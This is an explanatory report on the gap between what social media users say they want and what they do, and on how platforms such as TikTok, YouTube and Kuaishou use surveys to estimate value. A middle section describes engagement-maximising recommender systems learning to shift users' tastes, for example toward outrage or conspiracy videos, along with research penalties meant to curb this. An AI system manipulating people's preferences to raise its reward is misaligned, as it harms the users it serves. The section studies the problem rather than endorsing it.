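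General values are even further removed from particular posts. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues. They surveyed each person on a standard list of 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in the person's feeds against the same list. The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the person's values than posts that matched them. The researchers blame engagement ranking, because users respond more readily to posts that clash with their views than to posts they agree with.

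People may want to see a post even if it conflicts with their values. A man who values humility, for example, may enjoy watching boastful boxers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) likewise cautions that what people want in a feed may differ from their personal values. In its second experiment, people set the weight of each value themselves.

### Time people would rather spend elsewhere

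*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) examines how long people spend looking at posts, whereas the earlier comparisons were about which posts they see. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, about 40% said they wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42% wanted no change.

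It is easy to say one wants to cut down, so the researchers let a random group set a daily time limit for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and people usually could not override them on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 89% did, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. This is good evidence that they did want to cut down, though the choices they made a day ahead conflicted with those they made with the app open.

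The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that part of social media use is habit. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to both results and estimate that people would use social media 31% (48 minutes a day) less if they had no self-control problems.

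Participants varied widely around this average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions and is about twice the reduction that the limits achieved. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, so simply offering the feature would probably have had less effect. On the other hand, the experiment took place before short videos became so popular, and the estimate rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble the American population.

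People's statements may even understate the problem. *Digital Addiction* (2022), the original paper on the experiment, also reports evidence that people are partly unaware of their lack of self-control. In the two-selves model, people who misjudge the pull of a feed may keep returning even when each visit leaves them worse off.

People can value social media and still wish they used it less. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

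### How answers mislead

What people say they want is also an imperfect guide, partly because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A person might rate a report on pension reform above a video of celebrities arguing because that answer seems more respectable.

Agan and colleagues tried to prevent this by not telling participants that the study was about race. When they asked 50 participants to guess its purpose, none mentioned race or bias. The researchers also point out that anyone who wanted to hide a racial preference would have had to keep a running tally of their ratings across dozens of posts. Kim and colleagues used imaginary people partly for the same reason, so that participants would not have to defend their own tastes.

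The Twitter answers give some indirect evidence that participants were not mainly trying to look tolerant, since they rejected attacks on their opponents less readily than attacks on their own side. But none of these studies measured how far people adjust their answers to look good, so the size of this bias in ratings of posts remains uncertain.

Hypothetical choices create a different problem, because people do not have to live with their answers. Someone can say "yes" to a long investigative article without reading for half an hour, and participants in the Twitter study could say "yes" to every tweet. The ten coins were a stricter test, since a coin given to one post could not go to another, but the feed participants were choosing posts for did not exist. The time limits are the best evidence here, because people who set a low limit were locked out of the app the next day.

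People also plan to watch things they think they should, then put them off. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman followed customers of an online DVD rental service for four months. They found that the same customers kept "should" films, such as documentaries, significantly longer than "want" films, such as action films. Customers were also more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented a "should" film before a "want" film.

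The second effect was small. The chance of a reversal rose by 1.3% from a baseline of 12%. Even if that means 1.3 percentage points, it is about one extra reversal in every 77 pairs of films. The records show when customers returned a film, not whether they watched it, so they are good evidence that people order worthy films they are in no hurry to watch, but weaker evidence that people order films they don't want at all.

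The difference in how long people kept the films shrank as they gained experience with the service. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman suggest that customers learned to resist temptation. If so, their original orders were a better guide to what they wanted than what they actually watched. Another possibility is that customers stopped ordering films they only wished they wanted to see, in which case what they watched was the better guide.

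People may sincerely say what they want but not know enough to choose it. Two of Kim and colleagues' participants tried to build educational and trustworthy feeds but knew too little about the news sources to tell good from bad, so their feeds ended up much like the one ranked by engagement. A company would have learned what these two wanted by asking about their values, not by asking them to choose posts. Surveys also leave out the views of people who don't respond.

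### Which posts, and how many

For most individual posts, the gap looks small. Twitter's algorithm showed people no more unwanted tweets overall than a list of the newest tweets did. For political tweets, choosing tweets based on people's behaviour produced about one extra unwanted tweet in every 17, a modest difference for one reader that could add up across a large platform. On Facebook, the share of posts from people of the user's own race differed by about 15 percentage points between the posts users most wanted and those they responded to, but the study included only 104 people. For unreliable news and posts that conflict with people's values, the evidence suggests a gap but does not reliably show how large it is for ordinary users.

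The gap between how much time people spend and how much they want to spend is much larger, at nearly a third of use on average. It is concentrated among some users, and others have almost none. This is compatible with the small gap for individual posts, because someone can read a hundred tweets, be happy to see more like each of them, and still wish they had stopped after thirty. A company that asked only about individual posts would conclude that this user was satisfied and miss the overuse.

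## Which preferences should count when they conflict or change?

Even if a company could perfectly measure the gap between what people say they want and what they do, it would still have to decide which to serve. Suppose a news app user called Ruth enjoys celebrity gossip every evening, says she wants foreign news, and is glad afterwards to have read either. Only one story can go at the top of her feed. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards for deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and these standards lead to different feeds.

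| Standard | What counts | What the app should put first |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choice | What Ruth picks | Gossip |
| Stated wish | What she says she wants | Foreign news |
| Considered preference | What she would pick with good information, real alternatives and self-control | Unknown until she has had them |
| Second-order desire | Which of her desires she wants to act on | Depends on what she meant by asking for foreign news |
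| Welfare-relevant choice | What she picks consistently, ignoring choices that rest on a misunderstanding | Either, if her choices vary with the circumstances |
| Interests | What is good for her, whether or not she wants it | Probably foreign news |

Asking Ruth afterwards would not settle the matter, because she is glad of either story. We also can't dismiss her evening choice as a plain failure of self-control, because she has no regrets, unlike the party guest who eats crisps while hoping the host will take them away.

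### Choices and requests

The argument for following Ruth's choices is largely that no one else should decide for her. The economist John Harsanyi called this principle "preference autonomy". *Desire-fulfillment theory*, a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Well-Being*, quotes him as writing that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". If Ruth reads gossip to unwind after a hospital shift, her choice takes account of the shift, which the app has no information about.

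But Harsanyi's principle protects wants, and a click is only evidence of a want. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a record of choices mixes people's values with impulse, social pressure, addiction and passing fads, with no way to tell them apart. Ruth might click on a story because she loves gossip, because her colleagues will be discussing it, or because the headline promised more than the article delivered. A defender of choice can fairly reply that she is glad afterwards, which makes the less flattering explanations unlikely, but this reply relies on evidence other than her choice.

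Following Ruth's request is appealing for a different reason. She was thinking beyond a single evening when she made it, and a company that acts on it is doing as she asked. The usual objection is that people ask for what sounds respectable. A harder problem is that requests can conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Obeying the later request would defeat the purpose of the earlier one, which was to limit her later choices, but obeying the earlier one would prevent an adult from changing her mind about what to eat.

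One compromise is to let people change such an instruction but delay the change until the next day, as with the time limits that Allcott and colleagues tested. Ruth's request is simpler to meet because she never asked the app to hide gossip. The app can make sure good foreign news is available without overriding what she chooses at nine in the evening.

### Better conditions for choosing

Ruth might choose differently under better conditions, which is the idea behind considered preference. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) requires good information, real alternatives and self-control for a preference to count as considered. Ruth may skip foreign news because the reports she sees don't explain the history of the conflict, and she may not know that the app also publishes a short daily explainer.

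Poor options can also change what people want. Philosophers use the term adaptive preferences for desires that have narrowed to fit what is available. Suppose the only foreign coverage the app had offered Ruth for ten years was dull, and she now sincerely said that the subject bored her. Her choices and her statements would then both favour a feed full of gossip. A company that relied on either would see no problem, but one that considered what she would want on reflection would at least have a reason to ask what she has missed.

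People can too easily dismiss a taste they dislike as adapted. An editor with a low opinion of gossip could say that Ruth enjoys it only because commercial media never gave her anything better. The best safeguard is for an editor who suspects this to offer her better options and let her choose. If she still prefers gossip after a month of clear, well-written foreign reports, the editor's claim is much weaker, but not refuted, since a taste formed over ten years may survive a month of alternatives.

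A more basic objection is that nobody can observe what a person would want under ideal conditions. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* argues that defining people's good by what they would prefer if they were fully informed is unworkable. One difficulty is that information changes the person who receives it. A Ruth who had absorbed every report from every war might be too distressed to enjoy anything, which would make her a poor adviser on what the actual Ruth should read. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) adds that the usual list of ideal conditions favours calm reflection, although some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

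*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* concludes that philosophers and economists are justified in relying on specific versions of these theories. A modest version seems workable for a news app. The company would correct particular faults, such as a misleading headline or an explainer that nobody can find, and then look again at what Ruth picks, so it would not have to guess what she would read if she knew everything.

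### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. Lecture notes from Pomona College set out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as read gossip. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Someone with a second-order volition also wants that first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but does not want that craving to make him take the drug.

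When Ruth says she wants foreign news, she may mean that she would like to read some, that she wishes she found it more interesting, or that she wants her interest in the world to prevail over her interest in gossip when the two compete in the evening. Only in the third case has she asked the app to rank gossip lower.

Frankfurt's account is attractive because it distinguishes between people who behave identically. An unwilling addict takes a drug but wants not to be moved by his desire for it, and he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. A willing addict takes the same drug and is delighted with his condition. Click data can't distinguish a reader who hates her gossip habit from one who is happy with it, though a company that cared about its users would surely want to know the difference.

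Critics ask why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire. If Ruth's wish to care about foreign affairs has authority only because she endorses it, that endorsement seems to need a further endorsement, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt responded by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to "satisfaction", an absence of restlessness or resistance. His later answer favours gossip here, since Ruth reads it gladly and without resistance.

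The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) raises two further difficulties. Someone could brainwash a person into endorsing a motive. And people who act against their own better judgement can still be acting on their own authority, as when someone knowingly abandons a plan. Franklin and colleagues also point out that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. Ruth's wish to be better informed, for example, may be too faint to outweigh the pleasure she takes in gossip.

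### When choices contradict each other

Economists have a way to avoid asking which desire is the real one. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, which appeared in a journal the following year, judge welfare by choices alone but rely only on those that agree with each other. They describe each choice by the set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what the person picks but that an outsider should not count as part of the options. Examples are the time of the decision and which option is the default. Their central definition is roughly this:

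x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Bernheim and Rangel say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available. Suppose Ruth picks foreign news when she plans her week's reading on Sunday, but picks gossip when the evening comes. She sometimes picks each when both are available, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. If she never picks an advertisement for diet pills when either story is available, both stories rank above the advertisement. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking contains no cycles, and that no other criterion can settle more cases without overruling some of the person's choices.

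The ranking can settle more cases if the analyst first removes choices that rest on a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and walk into traffic coming from the right. Their choice to step out does not show that they wanted to be hit. Similarly, if Ruth clicks on a headline announcing a divorce that the article does not report, she has chosen a story about the divorce, not the article she got. To exclude her click, the analyst needs evidence that she misperceived her options, not just that her choice looks unwise.

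Asking Ruth whether her Sunday choice or her evening choice should count would not settle the conflict, because she would have to answer at some particular time. If she answers on Sunday, she is again choosing at a distance from the pleasure of reading gossip, and the dispute is about whether that distance improves her judgement. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that a choice between choices is just one more choice. This is also a problem for anyone who hopes to settle such conflicts with second-order desires.

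Where their standard accepts both stories, the company remains free to pick whichever earns more. Edelman and colleagues object that choices cannot determine which conditions are ancillary, so analysts have to bring in their own view of what matters. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw this line differently, but answer that their method at least shows exactly where the analysts disagree. They also prove that when a person's inconsistencies are small, ordinary revealed preference gives nearly the right answer. That is mildly reassuring about individual posts, for which the measured gap looks small. But the studies that measured this gap compared feeds and reactions with people's answers, and did not compare choices made in different circumstances.

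### Interests and paternalism

The last standard is what is good for Ruth, whether or not she wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of a good life into three groups, according to whether they rest on pleasure, on desire or on a list of objective goods. If only pleasure matters, gossip and foreign news are about equally good for Ruth. If knowledge is good for people even when they don't want it, foreign news has an advantage. Such a list is attractive because poor options cannot distort it, so knowledge would still be good for a reader who has lost all interest in the world.

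Reichlin describes two common complaints about objective lists, that they offer no principled way to decide what belongs on them and that they alienate people from their own desires. He thinks an account of what makes things desirable can answer the first complaint and weaken the second. Even if he is right, a news app would struggle to apply that account. For example, gossip that Ruth discusses with her sister every week may do more for friendship than an article on trade talks does for knowledge.

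Overriding people's wishes for their own good is paternalism, and a company with millions of users has little insight into what is good for each of them. Defenders of paternalism can rightly point out that the app will influence Ruth whatever it does, because every feed has to put something first. But some kinds of influence respect her more than others. Franklin and colleagues describe libertarian paternalism, which allows an institution to guide people towards their own goals without coercing them or changing those goals. Given what Ruth has asked for, putting a foreign report first and gossip second would qualify, but moving gossip to position 400 would in practice remove it from her feed.

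Bernheim and Rangel would replace a person's choices only when most of them are suspect, as with very young children or people with severe dementia. Even then, they would start from the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. Ruth is nowhere near this threshold. She should get both kinds of story, which nearly every standard allows, and the app has no good reason to make gossip hard to find. If she regretted her evenings, repeatedly asked for less gossip and wanted that request to take priority, the case for demoting it would be much stronger, because several kinds of evidence, each imperfect on its own, would agree.

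### When the feed changes the taste

What Ruth reads may change what she likes, so the app may shape her preferences as well as discover them. Suppose the app can show her science posts, which get 0.6 clicks each on average, or posts meant to provoke outrage, which get 0.5. After seeing ten outrage posts, she develops a taste for them, and each later one gets 0.8.

A short-sighted system compares the next click only. It picks science every time and earns 20 × 0.6 = 12 clicks over twenty showings. A long-horizon system considers all twenty together and picks outrage:

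(10 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.8) = 13 clicks

The plan that changes Ruth's taste gets one click fewer than the other plan over the first ten showings and two more over the next ten. The two plans tie at 15 showings, so any system that looks further ahead than that gets more clicks by changing her taste. Nobody has to program the system to manipulate her, because it only has to learn that people who have seen enough outrage click more.

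Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time, can produce this kind of planning. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) warn that companies increasingly use it to optimise long-term engagement, which creates an incentive to make users easier to satisfy. They also say that nobody had yet measured how much such harmful influence occurs in practice.

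Shortening the horizon does not reliably solve the problem. If outrage posts earned 0.7 clicks from the start, a system with a short horizon would choose them immediately and change Ruth's taste as a side effect. A short horizon also misses harms that take longer to appear. Clickbait wins the next click but makes people trust later recommendations less, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it, according to Carroll and colleagues (2024).

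A company could instead try to specify which version of Ruth it serves. If we assume for this example that clicks measure how much she values a post, the twenty showings have the following values.

| Whose preferences score the feed | Science feed | Outrage feed |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's at each moment | 12 | 13 |
| Ruth's at the start | 12 | 10 |
| Ruth's at the end | 12 | 16 |

The 2024 paper compares eight objectives, including these three, and finds a flaw in each. Scoring by her preferences at each moment rewards the system for changing them. In the paper's example, Bob values his first conspiracy video at −100, but watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will always convert him. Scoring by his final preferences gives the system even more reason to do so, because his original objection no longer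 counts at all. The same problem applies to Ruth's gladness, since a reader whom the app had taught to love outrage might also be glad afterwards.

Scoring by Ruth's initial preferences can hold her to tastes she no longer has, although it looks safer. If she had started out loving outrage, the system would keep supplying it after she had lost the taste. Scoring this way can also cause people to lose the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although living as one would make him hate it. An assistant serving his original ambition would turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

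### Influence compared with what?

To say that a feed changed someone, one has to say how that person would have developed otherwise. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues built this comparison into a penalty. Their system first learns from past behaviour how people's preferences respond to what they see. It then scores each possible policy by adding three quantities:

score = engagement judged by current preferences + engagement judged by starting preferences + engagement judged by "natural" preferences

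A person's natural preferences are those they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. A policy that changes people's tastes can do well when judged by their current preferences, but it does worse when judged by their earlier or natural preferences if they would have disliked what it showed.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, in an environment they had designed to reward manipulation. Without the penalty, a long-horizon system scored 7.49 for engagement, but −0.08 when they judged the same recommendations by users' starting preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. With the penalty, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but few companies would consider a 30% loss slight. The sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the researchers had trained the penalised system to maximise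 that sum. The result shows that such a penalty can restrain a system, but not whether real people would be better off.

The random recommender is the weak point because a random feed can itself change a user's tastes. Suppose Ruth's app plans forty showings ahead. A random feed might leave her tastes unchanged, but if half the available posts are outrage, it would show her ten of them by the twentieth showing and change her taste.

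| | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science feed, in either case | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Outrage feed, if a random feed leaves her taste alone | 29 | 20 | 20 | 69 |
| Outrage feed, if a random feed changes her taste | 29 | 20 | 26 | 75 |

The penalised system picks science in the first case and outrage in the second, so what counts as natural depends on what publishers have posted. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a rough stand-in for an ideal they could not test, in which a user takes in all the available content without any system selecting it.

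The cautious rule in Carroll and colleagues' later work has the same difficulty. They suggest allowing a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. If doing nothing means showing no feed, both of Ruth's twenty-post feeds pass, because each version of her gets something from every post. If it means splitting the feed evenly between science and outrage, that feed is worth 11 by her original taste and 14 by her changed taste. The science feed is worth 12 by both tastes, and the outrage feed is worth 10 by the original and 16 by the changed. Neither is allowed, because the science feed is worse than the even split for the changed Ruth and the outrage feed is worse for the original Ruth. The app can then show only the even split. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction will often be the only policy their rule permits, and that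 it is hard to define.

### Asking people how they want to change

Penalising a recommender for changing people's preferences also discourages changes they would welcome. If Ruth asks for foreign news and comes to love it, a comparison with random recommendations may flag her new interest as suspicious. Ashton and Franklin (2022) criticise this comparison for that reason in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They argue that only a person's meta-preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences, can distinguish welcome changes from manipulation.

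Some meta-preferences concern present tastes. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. Others concern future tastes. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on a whole cuisine. People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Ruth might be happy to acquire a taste by reading widely but object to acquiring it because an app had worn down her resistance.

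Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent before a recommendation changes someone's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. An app might tell a user that more posts like this could make them enjoy angry arguments, and ask whether they want that. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it has concluded from a few evenings that someone loves 1970s musicals, they can say whether that is a real taste or an anomaly.

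To ask the question honestly, the company would have to predict the effect on Ruth, which is hard. It would also have to decide when to ask. Ruth might refuse before seeing the ten outrage posts and approve afterwards, so this test also needs a baseline, a time when her meta-preferences were properly her own. That time may be hard to find because she has used feeds for years, and going back too far would tie her to views she held when she was much younger. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but concede that a system could set out to change them too. Asking her both before and after the posts would at least show whether her answers differ.

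### Reasons as well as rankings

Edelman and colleagues think these difficulties come from describing what people care about with preferences alone. A preference ranking records that Ruth put one story above another, but not why. Adding full information, or excluding choices made under bad conditions, relies on ideas about what matters that the ranking doesn't contain. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent people's reasons, how their values support one another and the social meaning of what they do.

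One method it describes uses a language model to interview people about what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. The method counts what they pay attention to as a value only if it is more than a means to something else. Ruth might explain that she wants to understand the countries her patients come from, and that she likes gossip because it gives her and her sister something to laugh about. The app could then look for stories that serve either purpose. A profile of a Nigerian film star might serve both, though neither her clicks nor her request for foreign news would have suggested it.

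People's reasons might also help to judge changes in their tastes. On one account that Edelman and colleagues discuss, a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or an omission. If Ruth turned to foreign news because she realised how little she knew about her patients' lives, she could explain what she had learned. If all she could say about outrage posts was that she now enjoyed them, the change would look more like drift. This test requires a theory of what counts as an improvement, but it doesn't require imagining a world without the app.

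Defenders of preference, following Harsanyi's principle, object that somebody has to decide that community is a value while a taste for gossip is not, and that person may simply be ranking their own interests above Ruth's. Edelman and colleagues reply that they want to fix only the form of values, as a grammar limits how people can speak without dictating what they say. But form can affect content, because a model that admits values and filters out tastes would give more weight to Ruth's wish for foreign news than to her wish for gossip, unless she could offer a serious reason for reading gossip.

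Bernheim and Rangel's approach suggests a more limited use of such interviews, in which a company could use Ruth's explanations to find out which of her choices rested on a mistake, then follow the rest. The company would still be guided by her choices, but this could not help with a choice she fully understood but made under the influence of a taste the app had given her. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative is still mostly theoretical, with few working implementations.

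## How do platforms use surveys and other signals to estimate value?

Large platforms can't interview a billion people about why they read what they do, so they ask a small sample of users one question about one item, then train software to predict how everyone else would have answered. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used these item-level surveys.

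### From one answer to a ranking score

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok places short surveys in its feed. One asks whether the user liked a video they just watched, with the options "I like it", "I don't like it" and a neutral answer. Another asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok. Users who say no, or say that only adults should see it, then pick a reason, such as hate, violence or spam.

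Companies usually choose at random which users to survey and which items to ask them about. Random selection matters because a small, active group produces most likes and reports, and some people use them strategically, for instance by reporting a rival's posts. A random survey also reaches people who never like or report anything.

The answers become training data. TikTok's model takes in facts about the user, such as language, region and device, together with facts about the video and its author, and estimates the probability of each possible answer. It can do this even for videos that no survey has covered. The system then adds the estimates to the value function:

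ranking score = scores for likes, shares and other actions + (weight × probability of a survey answer)

The formula has one such term for each answer the model predicts, and the weight on an answer like "I don't like it" can be negative.

In the opening section, posts X and Y scored 0.20 and 0.34 when a reply weighed ten times as much as a like. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that a user would call X "worth my time" and a 40% chance for Y. If the company multiplies these probabilities by a weight of 0.4 and adds them to the scores, Y still leads by 0.50 to 0.48. With a weight of 0.5, X leads by 0.55 to 0.54. As with replies, the order depends on the weight the company chooses.

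After TikTok launched its model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. The falls in reports and dislikes are more convincing because people report and dislike videos without being prompted by the survey used to train the model.

Predicting one person's survey answer is hard. One platform at the workshop said the correlation between predicted and actual answers is typically about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, the video with the higher prediction in a random pair would get the better answer only about 56% of the time. Such predictions are still useful to a system that picks a few videos from hundreds. Under the same assumption, actual answers for the tenth of videos with the highest predictions would average about 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean.

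Several platforms told the workshop that the same model could predict survey answers more accurately for some users than for others, and that its accuracy could also differ between kinds of content, such as cats and politics. These models often use past engagement to predict answers, and they have little other data where survey answers are scarce, so part of what looks like stated preference may be revealed preference.

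### YouTube's changing target

YouTube adopted surveys after two earlier measures of success proved inadequate. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering who spent more than a decade on YouTube's recommendation system, described this history in a 2021 blog post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*. The system at first treated a click as a sign of satisfaction, but in 2011 the company recognised that clicks could be misleading. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match, yet the system would count every click as a success.

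In 2012 YouTube added watch time as a signal, and views immediately fell by 20%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term. YouTube also made watch time a company goal, aiming for more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016.

But people also spend time on things they regret. Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It trained a model to predict how people it had not surveyed would rate videos, and checked the predictions against answers kept out of the training data. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a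 video ranking system with several competing objectives. Cunningham and colleagues identify the system as YouTube's and say its objectives included predicted survey answers.

YouTube still uses surveys. Its current help page for viewers lists them among its main signals, alongside watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and requests not to see something again. The page also says the homepage relies primarily on watch history. YouTube's advice to creators gives the algorithm two goals: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Neither page gives the weight of each signal.

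Without the weights, outsiders can't tell how far satisfaction has replaced time as the target. The question came up in a Los Angeles court in February 2026, where a young woman was suing YouTube and Meta over harm to her mental health. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that Goodrow testified that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people value. The woman's lawyer showed him company documents that treated viewer engagement as a priority, and had him describe features such as autoplay.

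Valued watchtime would not have settled the argument, because it still measures time. Three hours of four-star videos count for more than one hour of them, even if the viewer had meant to stop after one hour.

### What the question asks

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change people's answers. Workshop participants had often found that people answered differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. Answers also differed between whether they liked a post and whether it was good for the world. These questions measure different things, so a company chooses what to value when it writes the survey, before it sets any weights.

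Rating scales can also fail to separate good items from mediocre ones. Several participants said it was hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" was a low bar. YouTube once addressed this by making most of its answer options positive, ranging from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out wordings of a survey question until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify a more controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Users may well agree that posts the company identifies as misinformation are bad, but their answers are weak independent support for its judgement if it picked the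 question to match a judgement it had already made.

Asking people about the whole service could avoid some of these difficulties and might also reveal overuse. But one change to the ranking rarely affects overall satisfaction enough for an experiment to detect. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions. In a long-running comparison, this raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%. A Facebook document from 2020 described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Companies often ask about single items instead, partly because those answers respond to the changes engineers make.

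### The people who don't answer

Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform sends a survey to 1,000 people, half of whom are satisfied. Satisfied people answer 4% of the time and the rest 2% of the time. The platform gets 20 satisfied answers and 10 unsatisfied ones, and concludes that 67% of its users are satisfied.

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found this kind of bias in a large recommender system at Google (*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, 2020). Users answered about 2% of surveys, and the response rate was higher where ratings were higher. A model trained on these answers learns mostly from satisfied users and may wrongly predict what other users want.

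The usual way to correct for uneven survey response rates is to weight each answer by 1 divided by the probability of getting it, so that answers from groups less likely to respond count for more. If the platform knew each group's response rate, it could remove the bias.

| | People surveyed | Answers | Weight of each answer | People represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 500 | 20 | 1/0.04 = 25 | 500 |
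| Not satisfied | 500 | 10 | 1/0.02 = 50 | 500 |

But the platform can't calculate these weights, because it doesn't know how satisfied the people who don't answer are. It can only estimate response rates from things it observes, such as a person's past answers, their location or the video's topic. This works if those things explain why satisfaction differs between people who answer and people who don't. Suppose regular visitors answer 4% of surveys and 80% of them are satisfied, while occasional visitors answer 2% and 20% of them are satisfied. If the groups are the same size, the raw answers show 60% satisfaction, and weighting by type of visitor corrects this to 50%.

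But if the platform's data doesn't distinguish satisfied people from unsatisfied ones, its model will predict a 3% response rate for both groups. Every answer then gets the same weight, and the estimate stays at 67%. Christakopoulou and colleagues write that the method removes the bias only when the predicted response rates are accurate.

Very small response probabilities can also make the estimates unstable. If someone has a 0.1% chance of answering, their answer gets a weight of 1,000, so one mistaken tap could distort the model. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore set upper and lower limits on the weights, which makes the estimates more stable but reintroduces some of the bias.

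Their live test suggests that correcting for non-response is worthwhile even when the correction is imperfect. Compared with a model that ignored non-response, their model significantly reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. The reduction was largest among people who seldom answered surveys, but unsatisfying engagement rose slightly among those who answered most often. TikTok makes the same correction, using a second model to predict who will submit an answer.

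### Training on one view in ten thousand

Survey answers are so scarce that they can have almost no effect on a model that also learns from clicks. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tackles this problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. This gives at most about one answer per 10,000 views, while almost every view produces some behaviour to learn from.

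The question is "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the answers are "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". It appears below the video once the user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. The system that learns from the answers, EASQ, which Li and colleagues introduced in January 2026, keeps them apart from behaviour during training:

- **The main network** learns from behaviour which of two videos a user would prefer. It produces the ranking that users see.
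- **A questionnaire branch** learns from the answers to place satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. Its errors can change the branch itself and a small add-on to the main network, but not the rest of the main network. The main network can use the add-on's output but cannot alter it, so the mass of clicks can't overwrite what the answers taught.
- **An alignment step** compares the two. For each pair of videos where one got a better answer, training pushes the main network to favour that video more strongly, with the questionnaire branch as its reference point. Li and colleagues adapted this step from direct preference optimisation, a method for training chatbots on pairs of responses that people have compared.

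Training reduces the sum of three errors:

total error = behaviour error + λ₁ × questionnaire error + λ₂ × alignment error

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ control how much the answers count. In effect, they are weights on stated preference, set during training instead of in the ranking formula.

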